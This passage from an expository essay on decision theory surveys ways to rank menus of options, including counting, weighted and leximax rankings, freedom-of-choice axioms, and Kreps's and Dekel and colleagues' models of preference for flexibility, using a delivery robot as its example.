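- {a, b} ~ {a} ≽ {c}, so {a, b} ~ {a, b, c}.

The whole menu therefore ties with {a}, and the same steps work for larger menus. The condition does not refer to the agent's ranking of outcomes, so an observer who sees only choices between menus can test it and then infer the agent's tastes.

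Potoms and Lauwers give another characterization, for a fixed ranking of outcomes. One of their conditions is that if A ≽ B, then adding an outcome worse than B's best to B cannot make B better than A. An agent that likes spare options for their own sake will reject this condition. If A and B are both {3}, for example, the agent will prefer B once 2 is added to it.

The best-element ranking shows that an agent can rank all menus consistently, but it is hardly a preference for options. With ten outcomes, 512 of the 1,023 menus contain outcome 10, and those 512 all tie. An agent with this ranking never pays to lose an option it would use, and it is indifferent to losing all the others.

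### A ranking that strictly prefers more options

For an agent that strictly prefers larger menus, give outcome 1 the weight 1, outcome 2 the weight 2, outcome 3 the weight 4, and so on, doubling each time. Outcome *k* then has the weight 2ᵏ⁻¹. Rank menus by the total weight of their outcomes. With three outcomes, the order is as follows:

| Menu, best first | Total weight | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|
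| {1, 2, 3} | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 3 |
| {2, 3} | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 |
| {1, 3} | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 |
| {3} | 4 | 3 |
| {1, 2} | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 |
| {2} | 2 | 2 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |

The total of 7 is a score for the menu. The robot still gets only one of the three outcomes.

We can check the axioms for any number of outcomes at once:

- The ranking is complete and transitive because it compares numbers.
- The extension rule holds because better outcomes have larger weights.
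- Strict monotonicity holds because every weight is positive, so adding an outcome always raises the total.
- The upper half of dominance holds for the same reason.
- Strict independence holds, as it does for any ranking by totals.

A preference for larger sets of options violates only the lower half of dominance, which says that adding an option worse than everything in a set makes the set worse. It violates this rule every time the rule applies. Ranking sets by the total weight of their options conflicted with full dominance only because the lower half required some weights to be negative. Without the lower half, all the weights can be positive.

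| Condition | Best-element ranking | Doubling weights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive | Yes | Yes |
| Extension rule | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes |
| Strict monotonicity | No | Yes |
| Independence | Yes | Yes |
| Strict independence | No | Yes |
| Upper half of dominance | Yes | Yes |
| Lower half of dominance | No | No |

So an agent can strictly prefer every menu to each of its smaller subsets, rank every pair of menus and satisfy strict independence, however many outcomes there are. Consistency alone doesn't require it to leave any menus unranked.

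Other work gives these weights some support. Barberà and colleagues report a theorem by the economists Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy about several people who share a limited stock of options. If larger menus always offer more freedom, and moving options from one person to another can never increase everyone's freedom, then the options can be given weights so that menus rank by their total weight. Researchers in fair division also use doubling weights, though for people who receive everything in their bundle. *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (2019) uses them to turn a strict priority list of items into a sum of values, and *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) uses them to model personal priority lists with large gaps between the ranks.

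An agent can also drop the upper half of dominance instead of the lower half. If an adversary picks from the set, the upper half loses its justification, because the adversary will never choose a good extra outcome and adding one is therefore worthless. Negative weights can then be used in the same way. With weights of −4, −2 and −1 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3, every addition makes a set worse, and the ranking satisfies the lower half and strict independence.

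### Comparing menus from the top down

Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking opportunity sets*, had already characterized the ranking by doubling weights in another form, which Barberà and colleagues call the *indirect-utility leximax ordering*. It compares the best outcomes of two menus first. If they are the same, it compares the second-best outcomes, then the third-best, until it finds a difference. If one menu runs out of outcomes before then, the larger menu ranks higher.

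The menus {3, 5} and {1, 2, 5} both have outcome 5 at the top, so we compare their second-best outcomes, and {3, 5} wins because 3 is better than 2. The weights give the same answer, 20 against 19. The two methods always agree, because outcomes that both menus share add the same amount to both totals, and the best outcome they don't share weighs more than all the outcomes below it combined. For instance, outcome 4 has weight 8, while outcomes 1, 2 and 3 total 7.

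A leximax ordering for sets from which chance picks works the same way, except that when one set runs out first, the smaller set is better. This version satisfies both halves of dominance, but it breaks independence with only three outcomes. It ranks {3} above {2, 3} because {3} runs out first. If we add outcome 1 to both, neither runs out before the second comparison, and {1, 2, 3} ranks above {1, 3} because 2 is better than 1. The two orderings differ only in how they treat the set that runs out first, but the earlier one satisfies strict independence, while this one violates even the plain version.

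### An unwelcome extra option

Strict monotonicity has the odd consequence that adding even a terrible option improves a menu. Potoms and Lauwers describe adding the option of being beheaded at dawn to a menu of twelve equally good options. They quote Pattanaik and Xu, who think that even people who value freedom for its own sake would not normally count this as an increase in freedom. With doubling weights, however, the thirteenth option improves the menu a little.

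If beheading at dawn is the worst outcome, we can give it a weight of zero. The new ranking is monotone but not strictly monotone, and it still satisfies the extension rule, the upper half of dominance and strict independence. But this works for only one outcome. Suppose the agent could also be beheaded at noon, which is slightly better than at dawn. By the upper half of dominance, {dawn, noon} ≻ {dawn}. If we add a pleasant outcome to both menus, strict independence makes the menu with both beheadings strictly better than the menu with one. An agent that sees no value in having either beheading as an option once it has the pleasant outcome therefore has to give up strict independence.

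Potoms and Lauwers prefer a compromise that ranks menus by their best outcome and breaks ties by counting how many outcomes on the menu are equally best. Under this rule, removing one of the twelve good options makes the menu worse, but adding the beheading doesn't make it better. If no two outcomes are equally good, as in the examples here, the rule reduces to the best-element ranking, and the agent has no reason to prefer a larger menu unless the addition is a new best outcome.

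### What the agent gains from spare options

A robot that ranks menus by doubling weights never gives up a better best outcome for more choice. For example, it prefers {4} to {1, 2, 3}, by 8 to 7. Its preference for options only breaks ties between menus with the same best outcome. So if it picks its favourite menu and then its favourite outcome from that menu, it gets the same outcome as a robot that ranks menus by their best element alone.

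With other weights, the preference can lead the robot to a worse outcome. If outcomes 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 10, 11 and 12, the ranking still satisfies the extension rule, strict monotonicity and strict independence. But it puts {1, 2} above {3}, by 21 to 12, so the robot would end up with outcome 2 when it could have had outcome 3.

They also supply no motive for either. Barberà and colleagues observe that agents who are sure what they will want, and know exactly what will be available, rank sets of options only by the best outcome in each. A robot that is certain of its goal and its control gains nothing from being able to bring about outcome 2 as well as outcome 3. It would need another reason to value the extra option, such as doubt about its future goals or about which options will last. If it might pick outcome 2 by mistake, the extra option could harm it.

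## Ranking sets by the number of options

An agent might also want a choice for its own sake. In *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes argued that it is often reasonable to maximise one's later freedom of choice instead of current expected utility. One could object that a good utility function would already include the value of later freedom, but Suppes was deeply sceptical of utility functions that include everything.

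An agent that takes this advice needs to know which menus offer more freedom, and the simplest method is to count. The *counting ranking* puts one menu above another if it contains more outcomes, and menus of the same size tie. With three outcomes it has three levels:

{1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ~ {1, 3} ~ {2, 3} ≻ {1} ~ {2} ~ {3}

The counting ranking, like ranking by doubling weights, is complete and transitive on all finite menus and satisfies the upper half of dominance but not the lower half. Unlike that ranking, it also violates the extension rule, because {1} ties with {3}. A delivery robot that ranks menus by counting is indifferent between being forced to deliver nothing and being forced to deliver everything.

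### Three axioms that leave only counting

In 1990 Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for measuring freedom of choice:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: all menus with one outcome tie, because none of them offers a choice.
- *Simple expansion monotonicity*: adding a second outcome to a menu that has one improves it.
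- *Strong independence*: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

Strong independence goes further than strict independence because it also preserves ties, and because it works in reverse when we remove a shared outcome.

The counting ranking is the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms. Barberà and colleagues give the full proof, which has two parts.

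The first part shows that menus of the same size tie. For menus with one outcome, this is the first axiom. To show that {1, 2} and {3, 4} tie, we go through {2, 3}, which shares an outcome with each:

- {1} ~ {3}, so {1, 2} ~ {2, 3} by strong independence, adding outcome 2.
- {2} ~ {4}, so {2, 3} ~ {3, 4} by strong independence, adding outcome 3.
- So {1, 2} ~ {3, 4} by transitivity.

The same method takes us from any size to the next. Suppose all menus with *n* outcomes tie, and take two menus A and B with *n* + 1. If they share an outcome, we remove it from both. The remaining menus have *n* outcomes each, so they tie, and by strong independence they still tie when we put the shared outcome back. If A and B share no outcome, we replace one outcome in B with one from A. The new menu shares an outcome with A and another with B, so it ties with both, and therefore A and B tie.

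The second part shows that a larger menu is better. Take {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}:

- {1, 2} ~ {4, 5}, because they are the same size.
- {1, 3} ≻ {1} by the second axiom, so {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 2}, adding outcome 2.
- So {1, 2, 3} ≻ {4, 5} by transitivity.

If one menu is larger by several outcomes, we repeat the middle line for each extra outcome. Together the two parts cover every pair of finite menus, so completeness follows from the theorem without being assumed.

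Each axiom is necessary. Without the first, ranking by doubling weights, or by any other positive weights, would also qualify. The first axiom forces all the weights to be equal, and adding up equal weights is the same as counting options. Without the second, all menus could tie. Without the third, a ranking could put every menu with two or more options above every single-option menu and make no further distinctions.

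Many people found the result too naive to accept, including Pattanaik and Xu, according to Barberà and colleagues. A proof that three plausible axioms imply ranking sets by size can also be a reason to doubt one of the axioms.

### Hopping home from the office

The economist Amartya Sen criticized the first axiom with an example about getting home from work. In one case he can only hop home on one leg, and in the other he can only walk. Both menus have one item, so they rank equally under the axiom. Sen, who would rather walk, thought it absurd to say that both give him the same effective freedom. The second axiom has a similar problem, because being able to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

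One reply is that walking is better, but not because it involves more freedom of choice. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, makes this reply to another of Sen's examples, which compares being ordered to read the book you would have chosen anyway with being ordered to read one you would not have chosen. Neither order leaves you a choice, so any difference between them must come from something other than freedom of choice. Gustafsson suggests that Sen is using "freedom" in a wider sense that includes living as one would choose to live. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, similarly argues that the quality of our options affects the value of our freedom but not how much of it we have.

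This reply defends counting as a measure of freedom, but it does not make counting a sensible preference for an agent. An agent choosing between menus has to consider everything it cares about, including how it gets home. Counting would make more sense if the agent's goal had yet to be chosen at random, with every outcome equally likely to become its favourite.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued that options can be valuable even if nobody would take them. Someone who has ten options instead of only the best one can turn down nine and be responsible for doing so, and Hurka thinks this kind of agency is good in itself. Gustafsson responds with the example of an employee whose boss gives her the right to take any lower salary she likes. She can now refuse many more salaries, but there seems to be nothing good about being able to do so.

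Gustafsson also has a more general argument. He starts with a menu containing only a free insurance policy, then adds two more free policies that differ from it only in ways nobody could rationally care about. This seems to add no valuable freedom. Next he makes the two new policies worse, until one is a policy you have to pay for and the other is no insurance at all. Making options worse cannot add valuable freedom either, so the final menu offers no more of it than the free policy alone. But Hurka could reject the first step, since even a duplicate is something to turn down, so the argument will mainly persuade people who already think duplicates are worthless.

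Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, object to the second axiom on different grounds. An agent that is unsure how good a new option is may not want it added, so they replace the axiom with one that expresses aversion to uncertainty. This objection is weaker if the agent can decline unfamiliar options.

### What counts as one option

Before we can count options, we have to decide what counts as a separate option. Sen gives the example of someone who can have a car and is then offered a second one that is much the same except for a defective gearbox. If each car counts as an option, the offer doubles the number of options.

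Suppose the delivery robot can either finish its day in outcome 3, with every parcel delivered, or go to a depot that offers {1, 2}. Counting outcomes ranks the depot higher, by two to one. But if the robot can park in any of three bays after delivering everything, we could equally describe {3} as a menu of three outcomes, which would then rank higher by three to two. This is a serious difficulty when outcomes are *complete* ways for things to turn out, because a difference in any detail, such as which bay the robot parks in, makes two outcomes distinct.

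The political theorist Keith Dowding proposed that two options are different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This rule would count the three parking bays as one option if nobody has a reason to prefer one bay to another, but it would still count the two cars separately, because it is rational to prefer the one with a working gearbox. The number of options would then depend on which preferences are rational, so the count would no longer be independent of what the options are worth.

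Counting options also fails to rank some infinite menus as we would expect. A car that can stop anywhere on a road has infinitely many options, whether the road is one kilometre long or ten. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, proposed axioms for menus of this kind, such as the combinations of goods that a shopper can afford. Barberà and colleagues give ranking by volume as an example that satisfies one such set of axioms. Volume, or length for a road, ranks the longer road higher. But every finite menu has a volume of zero, so ranking by volume no longer places {1, 2} above {1}.

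Volume also depends on what we measure. Suppose one vehicle can travel at any speed from 10 to 20 km/h, and another from 30 to 50. The second has the wider range of speeds, 20 km/h against 10, but the first has the wider range of times to travel a kilometre, 3 minutes against 0.8. Both descriptions cover the same journeys, so this is the same problem as with the parking bays.

Some researchers measure the diversity of a menu instead of its size. Gustafsson uses an approach from the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, in which a new option adds diversity only if it has a relevant attribute that no option on the menu already has. The defective car adds no diversity, as long as a broken gearbox is not a relevant attribute. Gustafsson thinks bad attributes cannot be relevant, because otherwise each lower salary would make the employee's menu more diverse by adding the attribute of impoverishment.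 So this measure also requires judging beforehand which features of an option are good.

### A contradiction between freedom axioms

If we need such judgements anyway, we could try to count only the options that matter. Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, took this approach eight years before Pattanaik and Xu, who did not know of their work. They call an option *significant* if some reasonable person in the agent's position would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. They then consider three principles:

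- All menus with one option tie.
- Adding a significant option improves a menu.
- Adding an insignificant option leaves a menu exactly as good as it was.

Their example is a prisoner who spends every night in a locked cell. One night the guards leave the cell unlocked, but they will shoot anyone who comes out. Every reasonable person prefers staying in the cell to being shot, so the three principles contradict one another:

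- {stay, shot} ≻ {shot}, because staying is significant.
- {shot} ~ {stay}, because neither menu offers a choice.
- {stay} ~ {stay, shot}, because being shot is insignificant.

By transitivity, {stay, shot} would have to be better than itself. The proof needs only two options, compared with three for the Barberà-Pattanaik theorem and six for the Kannai-Peleg theorem. It doesn't assume dominance, independence or completeness. So a preference for options can lead to contradictions even though the two theorems about chance don't apply to it.

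We can avoid this contradiction by giving up any one of the three principles. Barberà and colleagues describe the following rankings, each of which gives up one principle and satisfies the other two as long as reasonable people are never indifferent between two options. Each ranking scores a menu by counting something.

| What the ranking counts | {shot} | {stay} | {stay, shot} | Principle it violates |
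|---|---|---|---|---|
| All options on the menu | 1 | 1 | 2 | Insignificant additions change nothing |
| Options on the menu that some reasonable person would put first | 1 | 1 | 1 | Significant additions help |
| Options anywhere that no reasonable person with this menu would miss | 1 | 2 | 2 | Menus with one option tie |

The counting ranking scores a menu by its number of options. Pattanaik and Xu later studied a ranking that counts only the options some reasonable person would choose from the menu. Oddly, adding an option can lower a menu's score under this second ranking. If reasonable people disagree about whether to buy insurance or skip it, the menu {buy, skip} scores 2. If we add free insurance, which everyone prefers to both, the score drops to 1 because everyone would choose the free insurance.

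The third ranking comes from the economist James Foster. An option counts, even if it is not on the menu, when every reasonable person can find something on the menu that they like at least as much. {stay} scores 2 because both staying in the cell and being shot count, since every reasonable prisoner likes staying at least as much as being shot. If there is only one reasonable preference, the score depends only on the menu's best option, so Foster's ranking becomes the best-element ranking.

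Sugden argues that the conflict arises because people value choice for more than one reason. A menu can be good because it caters for many tastes, or because it makes us think hard and so develops our faculties. In Sugden's example, patients choose between a painful dental operation and one with side effects. Adding a version with neither drawback serves every patient better, but the choice no longer requires any thought.

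Gustafsson draws a more radical conclusion, that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake, only as a means to other things. To support it, Gustafsson proves a similar contradiction from weaker principles. The prisoner is perhaps better off with {stay, shot} than with {shot} only because the outcome is better, so the new proof starts from options about which reasonable people disagree:

- {buy, skip} ≻ {buy}, because one may reasonably prefer either.
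- {buy, skip, free} ≽ {buy, skip}, because an addition does no harm.
- {free} ~ {buy, skip, free}, because clearly worse options make no difference.
- So {free} ≻ {buy}, although neither menu offers any choice.

Gustafsson replies to Sugden that even if choice is valuable for several reasons, the contradiction returns when we combine those reasons into one overall value of freedom.

These results don't make a preference for options inconsistent. The last line is absurd only if the ranking measures freedom of choice and nothing else. If an agent also cares which outcome it gets, the extension rule requires {free} ≻ {buy}. Such an agent has no reason to accept that all one-option menus tie, and both proofs fail without that principle.

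### Combining number and quality

An agent that cares about both its final outcome and the size of its menu needs a way to combine the two. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu considered two simple rules in *Ranking opportunity sets*:

- *Quality first*: compare the menus' best outcomes, and if they are the same, prefer the larger menu.
- *Number first*: prefer the larger menu, and if they are the same size, compare their best outcomes.

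Quality first and number first both satisfy the extension rule, so both avoid the tie between hopping and walking. But quality first ranks {3} above {1, 2} because its best outcome is better, while number first ranks {1, 2} higher because it has more options.

Dutta and Arunava Sen (1996), in *Ranking opportunity sets and Arrow impossibility theorems*, compare this problem to an election with two voters. One voter ranks menus by their best outcome, and the other ranks them by the number of options. Kenneth Arrow proved that, under some apparently mild conditions, the only way to combine voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent ranking is to make one voter a dictator. Quality first and number first are dictatorships in this sense, because one voter always gets their way and the other only breaks ties. The analogy is not exact, since Arrow's voters can have any preferences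 and these two have fixed ones.

Dutta and Sen also consider weighted rules, under which neither voter is a dictator. A menu's score is a positive quality weight times the number of outcomes no better than its best, plus a positive number weight times the number of outcomes on the menu. Outcomes are numbered from worst to best, so the first count equals the best outcome's number. {3} therefore scores three times the quality weight plus the number weight, and {1, 2} scores twice the quality weight plus twice the number weight.

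| Rule | {3} | {1, 2} | Preferred menu | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality first | Best outcome 3 | Best outcome 2 | {3} | 3 |
| Number first | One outcome | Two outcomes | {1, 2} | 2 |
| Weighted: quality 2, number 1 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | {3} | 3 |
| Weighted: quality 1, number 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | {1, 2} | 2 |

With equal weights, the two menus tie. *Some remarks on ranking opportunity sets and Arrow impossibility theorems* (Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester, 2005) shows that Dutta and Sen's theorem characterizing the weighted rules is wrong, because the rules do not always satisfy one of its axioms. The paper also corrects the theorem.

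The weighted rules also have the problem of deciding what counts as one option. Suppose we distinguish two further outcomes between 2 and 3, so that the old outcome 3 becomes outcome 5. Under the rule in the last row, the menu containing it now scores 5 + 2 = 7 and beats {1, 2}, although nothing on either menu has changed.

An agent that puts number first can end up with a much worse outcome than it could have had. In the version with six outcomes, the robot prefers {1, 2} to {6}, so it delivers one parcel when it could have delivered all five. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin used this pattern to argue that choice has no value for its own sake. If it did, he reasoned, a choice between two worse options should sometimes be better than getting the best option without a choice. Dowding replied that someone who really values choice would find nothing strange in that. But putting number first goes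 further than valuing choice, because it ranks {1, 2} above {6} however much better outcome 6 is.

Quality first never makes the agent give up a better final outcome, but it violates even plain independence. It ranks {3} above {1, 2}. If we add outcome 4 to both menus, their best outcomes are the same, so size decides and the ranking reverses, with {1, 2, 4} above {3, 4}. Weighted rules can also reverse, as happens with these menus when quality has weight 2 and number has weight 1. Number first satisfies plain independence but not the strict version, because it ranks {3} above {2} but ties {3, 4} with {2, 4}.

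Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu therefore characterized the first two rules with a weaker condition, which applies strong independence only when the added outcome is worse than the best outcome of each menu. Ranking menus with doubling weights avoids such reversals and also never makes the agent give up a better final outcome. But it ranks {3, 5} above {1, 2, 5}, whereas quality first ranks {1, 2, 5} higher.

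Nicolas Gravel found a difficulty with combining freedom and preference in a different way. Gravel (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, examined a suggestion of Amartya Sen's that we rank menus by freedom of choice and use preferences to supplement that ranking. Gravel assumes that one menu offers more freedom than another only if it contains everything on the other and something else besides. A small example shows why this causes trouble. Suppose we prefer the larger menu whenever one contains the other, and otherwise compare best outcomes:

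- {1, 2, 4} ~ {3, 4}, because neither contains the other and both have outcome 4.
- {3, 4} ~ {1, 4}, for the same reason.
- {1, 2, 4} ≻ {1, 4}, because the first contains the second.

If the ranking were transitive, the first two lines would make {1, 2, 4} and {1, 4} tie, but they do not. The strict preferences alone cause no problem here, and Gravel shows that this holds more generally. A later version with the same title, *Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice* (Gravel 1998), considers preferences that depend on both the menu and the outcome chosen from it. Such preferences can be transitive only if freedom of choice has no importance of its own.

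Barberà and colleagues doubt that this result is as serious as it looks, because it depends on Gravel's restrictive assumption about when one menu offers more freedom than another. In the example, that assumption prevents us from saying that {1, 2, 4} offers more freedom than {3, 4}, even though it has more options. If we count options instead, {1, 2, 4} ranks above {3, 4} and {1, 4}, which tie, and the contradiction disappears.

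## Options as insurance against uncertain goals

An agent that cares only about the outcome it gets can still have a reason to prefer a larger menu if it must commit to a menu before it knows what it will want. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who must choose now which menu they will order from at a dinner several months away. If they already know that they will want fish, then {fish, steak} is no better for them than {fish}. If they instead prefer {fish, steak} to both {fish} and {steak}, they must be unsure what they will want to eat. With a single known taste, one dish would be at least as good as the other, so a menu with only that dish would be as good as the menu with both.

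According to Barberà and colleagues, several economists have used the same idea to explain why people hold money, arguing that money is useful partly because it gives its owner flexibility.

An agent that is unsure of its future goals does not know which outcome it will like best, so letters are better labels for the outcomes than numbers.

### Kreps's theorem

The paper in which Kreps characterized the best-element ranking is mainly about agents with this kind of doubt. In the model, the agent chooses a menu, then learns its goal, then picks the option that serves that goal best. Before it learns the goal, a menu A is worth

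V(A) = Σₛ p(s) × max{u(x, s) : x in A}

where:

- *s* is a possible future goal, and Σₛ means that we add up over all of them;
- *p(s)* is the probability the agent gives to having goal *s*;
- *u(x, s)* is how much option *x* is worth if the goal turns out to be *s*;
- *max* picks out the value of the best option on the menu for that goal.

Kreps's theorem covers complete and transitive rankings of the menus that can be made from finitely many options. It states that such a ranking orders menus by V, for some list of goals, probabilities and values, if and only if it satisfies two conditions. One is monotonicity. The other is a condition on ties:

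- If A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C.

If adding B to a menu A gains the agent nothing, then adding B to a larger menu that contains A also gains nothing. The formula implies this because B adds nothing to A only if, for every goal the agent thinks possible, A already contains something as good as anything in B, and this remains true when C is added to A.

The condition is reasonable for an agent that will take only one option from the menu, because it never needs two options that are useful only together. It would be unreasonable for an agent that receives everything on the menu. For that agent, a left shoe adds nothing to a hat, but it adds a lot to a hat and a right shoe.

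The converse is the surprising half of the theorem. Any agent that satisfies the two conditions ranks menus as if it were maximising expected value over a list of possible goals, even though the conditions do not refer to goals or probabilities.

The conditions are also very weak. If an agent strictly prefers every menu to each of its smaller subsets, A can tie with A ∪ B only when B is already part of A, so the condition on ties holds automatically. Any complete, transitive and strictly monotone ranking therefore has a representation of this kind, even a strange one. Barberà and colleagues give this example, with the letters changed:

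{a, b, c} ≻ {b, c} ≻ {a, c} ≻ {a, b} ≻ {a} ≻ {b} ≻ {c}

Option a is the best to have alone, but the best pair is the one without it. To explain this, imagine twelve equally likely goals, each of which the agent either achieves or fails to achieve. One of them requires a, two require b and three require c. Another four need either a or b, and the last two need either a or c. We can score each menu by how many of the twelve goals it serves:

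| Menu | Goals served |
|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 12 |
| {b, c} | 11 |
| {a, c} | 10 |
| {a, b} | 9 |
| {a} | 7 |
| {b} | 6 |
| {c} | 5 |

Option a serves the most goals, but only one of them requires a, so an agent that has both b and c loses little without it. Kreps's proof uses the same sort of all-or-nothing goals.

Many rankings pass the test, so passing it is weak evidence that an agent is sensible. The rule that puts the number of options first also passes, although with six outcomes it ranks {1, 2} above {6}. This is reasonable if the agent has doubts about its goals that would justify it, but not if the agent knows it will want outcome 6, and we can't tell which is the case from the ranking alone.

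### Two roads to the same delivery

Suppose the delivery robot must choose a depot tonight, and tomorrow morning its owner will tell it whether parcels or groceries matter. The robot thinks the two goals are equally likely. Three outcomes are possible:

- a: it delivers the parcels by the coast road, worth 3 if parcels matter and 0 otherwise.
- x: it delivers the parcels by the inland road, also worth 3 if parcels matter and 0 otherwise.
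- b: it delivers the groceries, worth 2 if groceries matter and 0 otherwise.

| Menu | Best value if parcels matter | Best value if groceries matter | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| {b} | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| {a, x} | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| {b, x} | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The robot prefers {a} to {b}. If we add x to both menus, it prefers {b, x} to {a, x}. This reversal violates even plain independence.

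The robot has made no mistake. Option x is a *substitute* for a, since it serves the same goal equally well, so a robot that has a gains nothing from x. A robot that has only b gains cover for the goal that b does not serve. In general, adding x to a menu A raises its value by

Σₛ p(s) × max{0, u(x, s) − the best value in A for goal s}.

The gain from adding an option depends on what the menu already contains, and it never increases as the menu grows. Independence fails when adding the same option to two menus improves the preferred menu so much less than the other that their ranking reverses.

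The same feature removes a difficulty with counting options. An agent that uses Kreps's formula can list the robot's three parking bays separately without inflating the value of the set, because bays that serve every goal equally well are worth no more together than one is alone.

It also gives a sensible answer about the menu with beheading at dawn. If no goal that the agent thinks possible would make it choose to be beheaded, adding that option leaves the menu's value unchanged. Ricardo Arlegi and Jorge Nieto, in work that Barberà and colleagues describe, point out that an agent may be sure of some preferences and unsure of others. Such an agent will value some additions and be indifferent to others. The two extremes are the best-element ranking, which suits an agent with no doubts, and rankings that strictly prefer every larger menu.

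The formula also shows how much the insurance is worth. If the robot has {a} and the probability that groceries will matter is *q*, adding b is worth 2*q*. At even odds that is 1, a large share of what the robot can expect to get. If the probability is one in a hundred, it is only 0.02, and the robot should not give up much to keep b available. The probability has to express the robot's own doubt, because an outside observer's doubt about what the robot wants gives the robot no reason to keep b.

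### What a ranking of menus reveals about goals

It is tempting to read Kreps's theorem backwards and infer an agent's possible goals from its choices between menus. Dekel and colleagues show why this does not work, using an agent with three options that simply prefers more options to fewer. Here are two accounts of its doubts, each with three equally likely goals:

| Possible goal | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
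|---|---|---|---|
| First account, goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First account, goal 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First account, goal 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second account, goal 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second account, goal 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second account, goal 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Because the goals are equally likely, we can add up the best values instead of averaging them. In the first account, every menu with one option scores 4, every pair scores 5 and the full menu scores 6. In the second account, the scores are 3, 5 and 6. Both accounts therefore produce the counting ranking, but they share no goals. Every goal in the first account leaves the agent indifferent between two options, while none in the second does. A list that combines all six goals would also work, so we cannot tell from the ranking how many goals the agent has in mind.

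We also cannot tell from the ranking whether the agent maximises expected value. Suppose it takes the goals of the first account, multiplies the best values for goals 1 and 2, and adds the best value for goal 3. This is a strange way to treat uncertainty, but Dekel and colleagues find other values for the options that give exactly the same ranking by addition alone.

Their remedy is to let menus contain lotteries. A menu with two items, option a and a coin toss between b and c, scores 5 in the first account (2 + 1.5 + 1.5) and 4.5 in the second (2 + 1 + 1.5). Adding a coin toss between a and b leaves the score at 5 in the first account, because for every goal one of the old items is at least as good. In the second account the score rises to 5, because an agent with goal 2 gets 1.5 from the new toss and only 1 from either old item. An agent that strictly prefers the longer menu therefore cannot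 have the doubts described in the first account.

Dekel and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the agent would rank lotteries by their expected value under every possible future goal, and the list of goals is finite, the agent's ranking of menus determines which future preferences are on the list. Given some technical conditions, such a list exists whenever the agent is indifferent to being allowed to toss a coin between items already on the menu. This requirement is mild because a coin toss between two items is never better than the better of the two.

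Once the list is fixed, we can use it to compare agents. If one agent values an addition to a menu whenever another agent does, the first agent's list must include every goal that gives the second a reason to want flexibility. This comparison has no clear meaning under Kreps's original theorem, because two agents with identical rankings can have lists of different lengths.

Dekel and colleagues recover the formula with simple addition over goals by applying the independence axiom of expected utility theory to menus. Their 2007 correction with Todd Sarver, *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, shows that two of the 2001 axioms were too weak to give the stated results and supplies stronger ones. Nehring (1999) derives the expected value of the best option differently, by studying an agent whose menu depends on how the world turns out.

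Even with lotteries, the robot's choices between menus don't determine its probabilities. If we lower the probability of parcels from one half to one quarter, raise the value of delivering them from 3 to 6, and lower the value of delivering groceries from 2 to 4/3, every menu keeps the same expected value. The robot will therefore make the same choices between menus whether it thinks parcels are unlikely but important or likelier but less important.

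Separating the probabilities of the goals from their relative importance takes more information. Dekel and colleagues suggest using something whose value does not depend on the goal, such as money for someone who is unsure only about what they will want to eat. Ahn and Sarver add data on what the agent later picks from its menus. If the agent anticipates its own choices correctly, these data and its preferences over menus together determine both quantities. Ahn and Sarver also describe agents that overlook some of the goals they will later have. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) instead uses menus that depend on observable events.

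None of these results requires that the agent can describe what might change its mind. Kreps later reinterpreted the theorem as a model of *unforeseen contingencies*, in which the agent knows that its picture of the world is incomplete and keeps options open for that reason. Dekel and colleagues do not settle whether such an agent foresees its possible goals or only behaves as if it did. They do consider one assumption unrealistic, which is that the agent knows every action it could take. In practice, failing to foresee the future includes failing to notice what one could do about it.

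### Options that may not last

An agent that is certain of its goal can also need spare options, because the ones it is counting on may disappear. A restaurant can run out of a dish on its menu, and a natural disaster can remove options that earlier decisions had left open. According to Barberà and colleagues, Koopmans's *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962) mentioned this reason for flexibility but did not pursue it. Barberà and Grodal modeled it in *Preference for flexibility and the opportunities of choice* (2011).

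In their model, a menu lists the options that the agent has not ruled out. Some of these options then randomly become unavailable, and the agent picks the best one left. Suppose the robot knows what it wants, so we can return to numbered outcomes. Outcome 3 is worth 10 but has only a 50% chance of still being available tomorrow. Outcomes 2 and 1 are worth 6 and 5, and both are certain to remain available. Ending up with no option is worth 0.

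- {3} is worth ½ × 10 = 5.
- {2} is worth 6.
- {1, 3} is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5.
- {1, 2} is worth 6.

Adding outcome 1 to {3} is worth 2.5, even though the robot would never pick it while outcome 3 was available. Independence fails again. The robot prefers {2} to {3}, but it prefers {1, 3} to {1, 2} because outcome 1 gives it a fallback if outcome 3 is unavailable. The extension rule also fails if we apply it to the outcomes themselves. The menu {3} no longer guarantees outcome 3, so {2} ranks above {3} even though outcome 3 is better than outcome 2.

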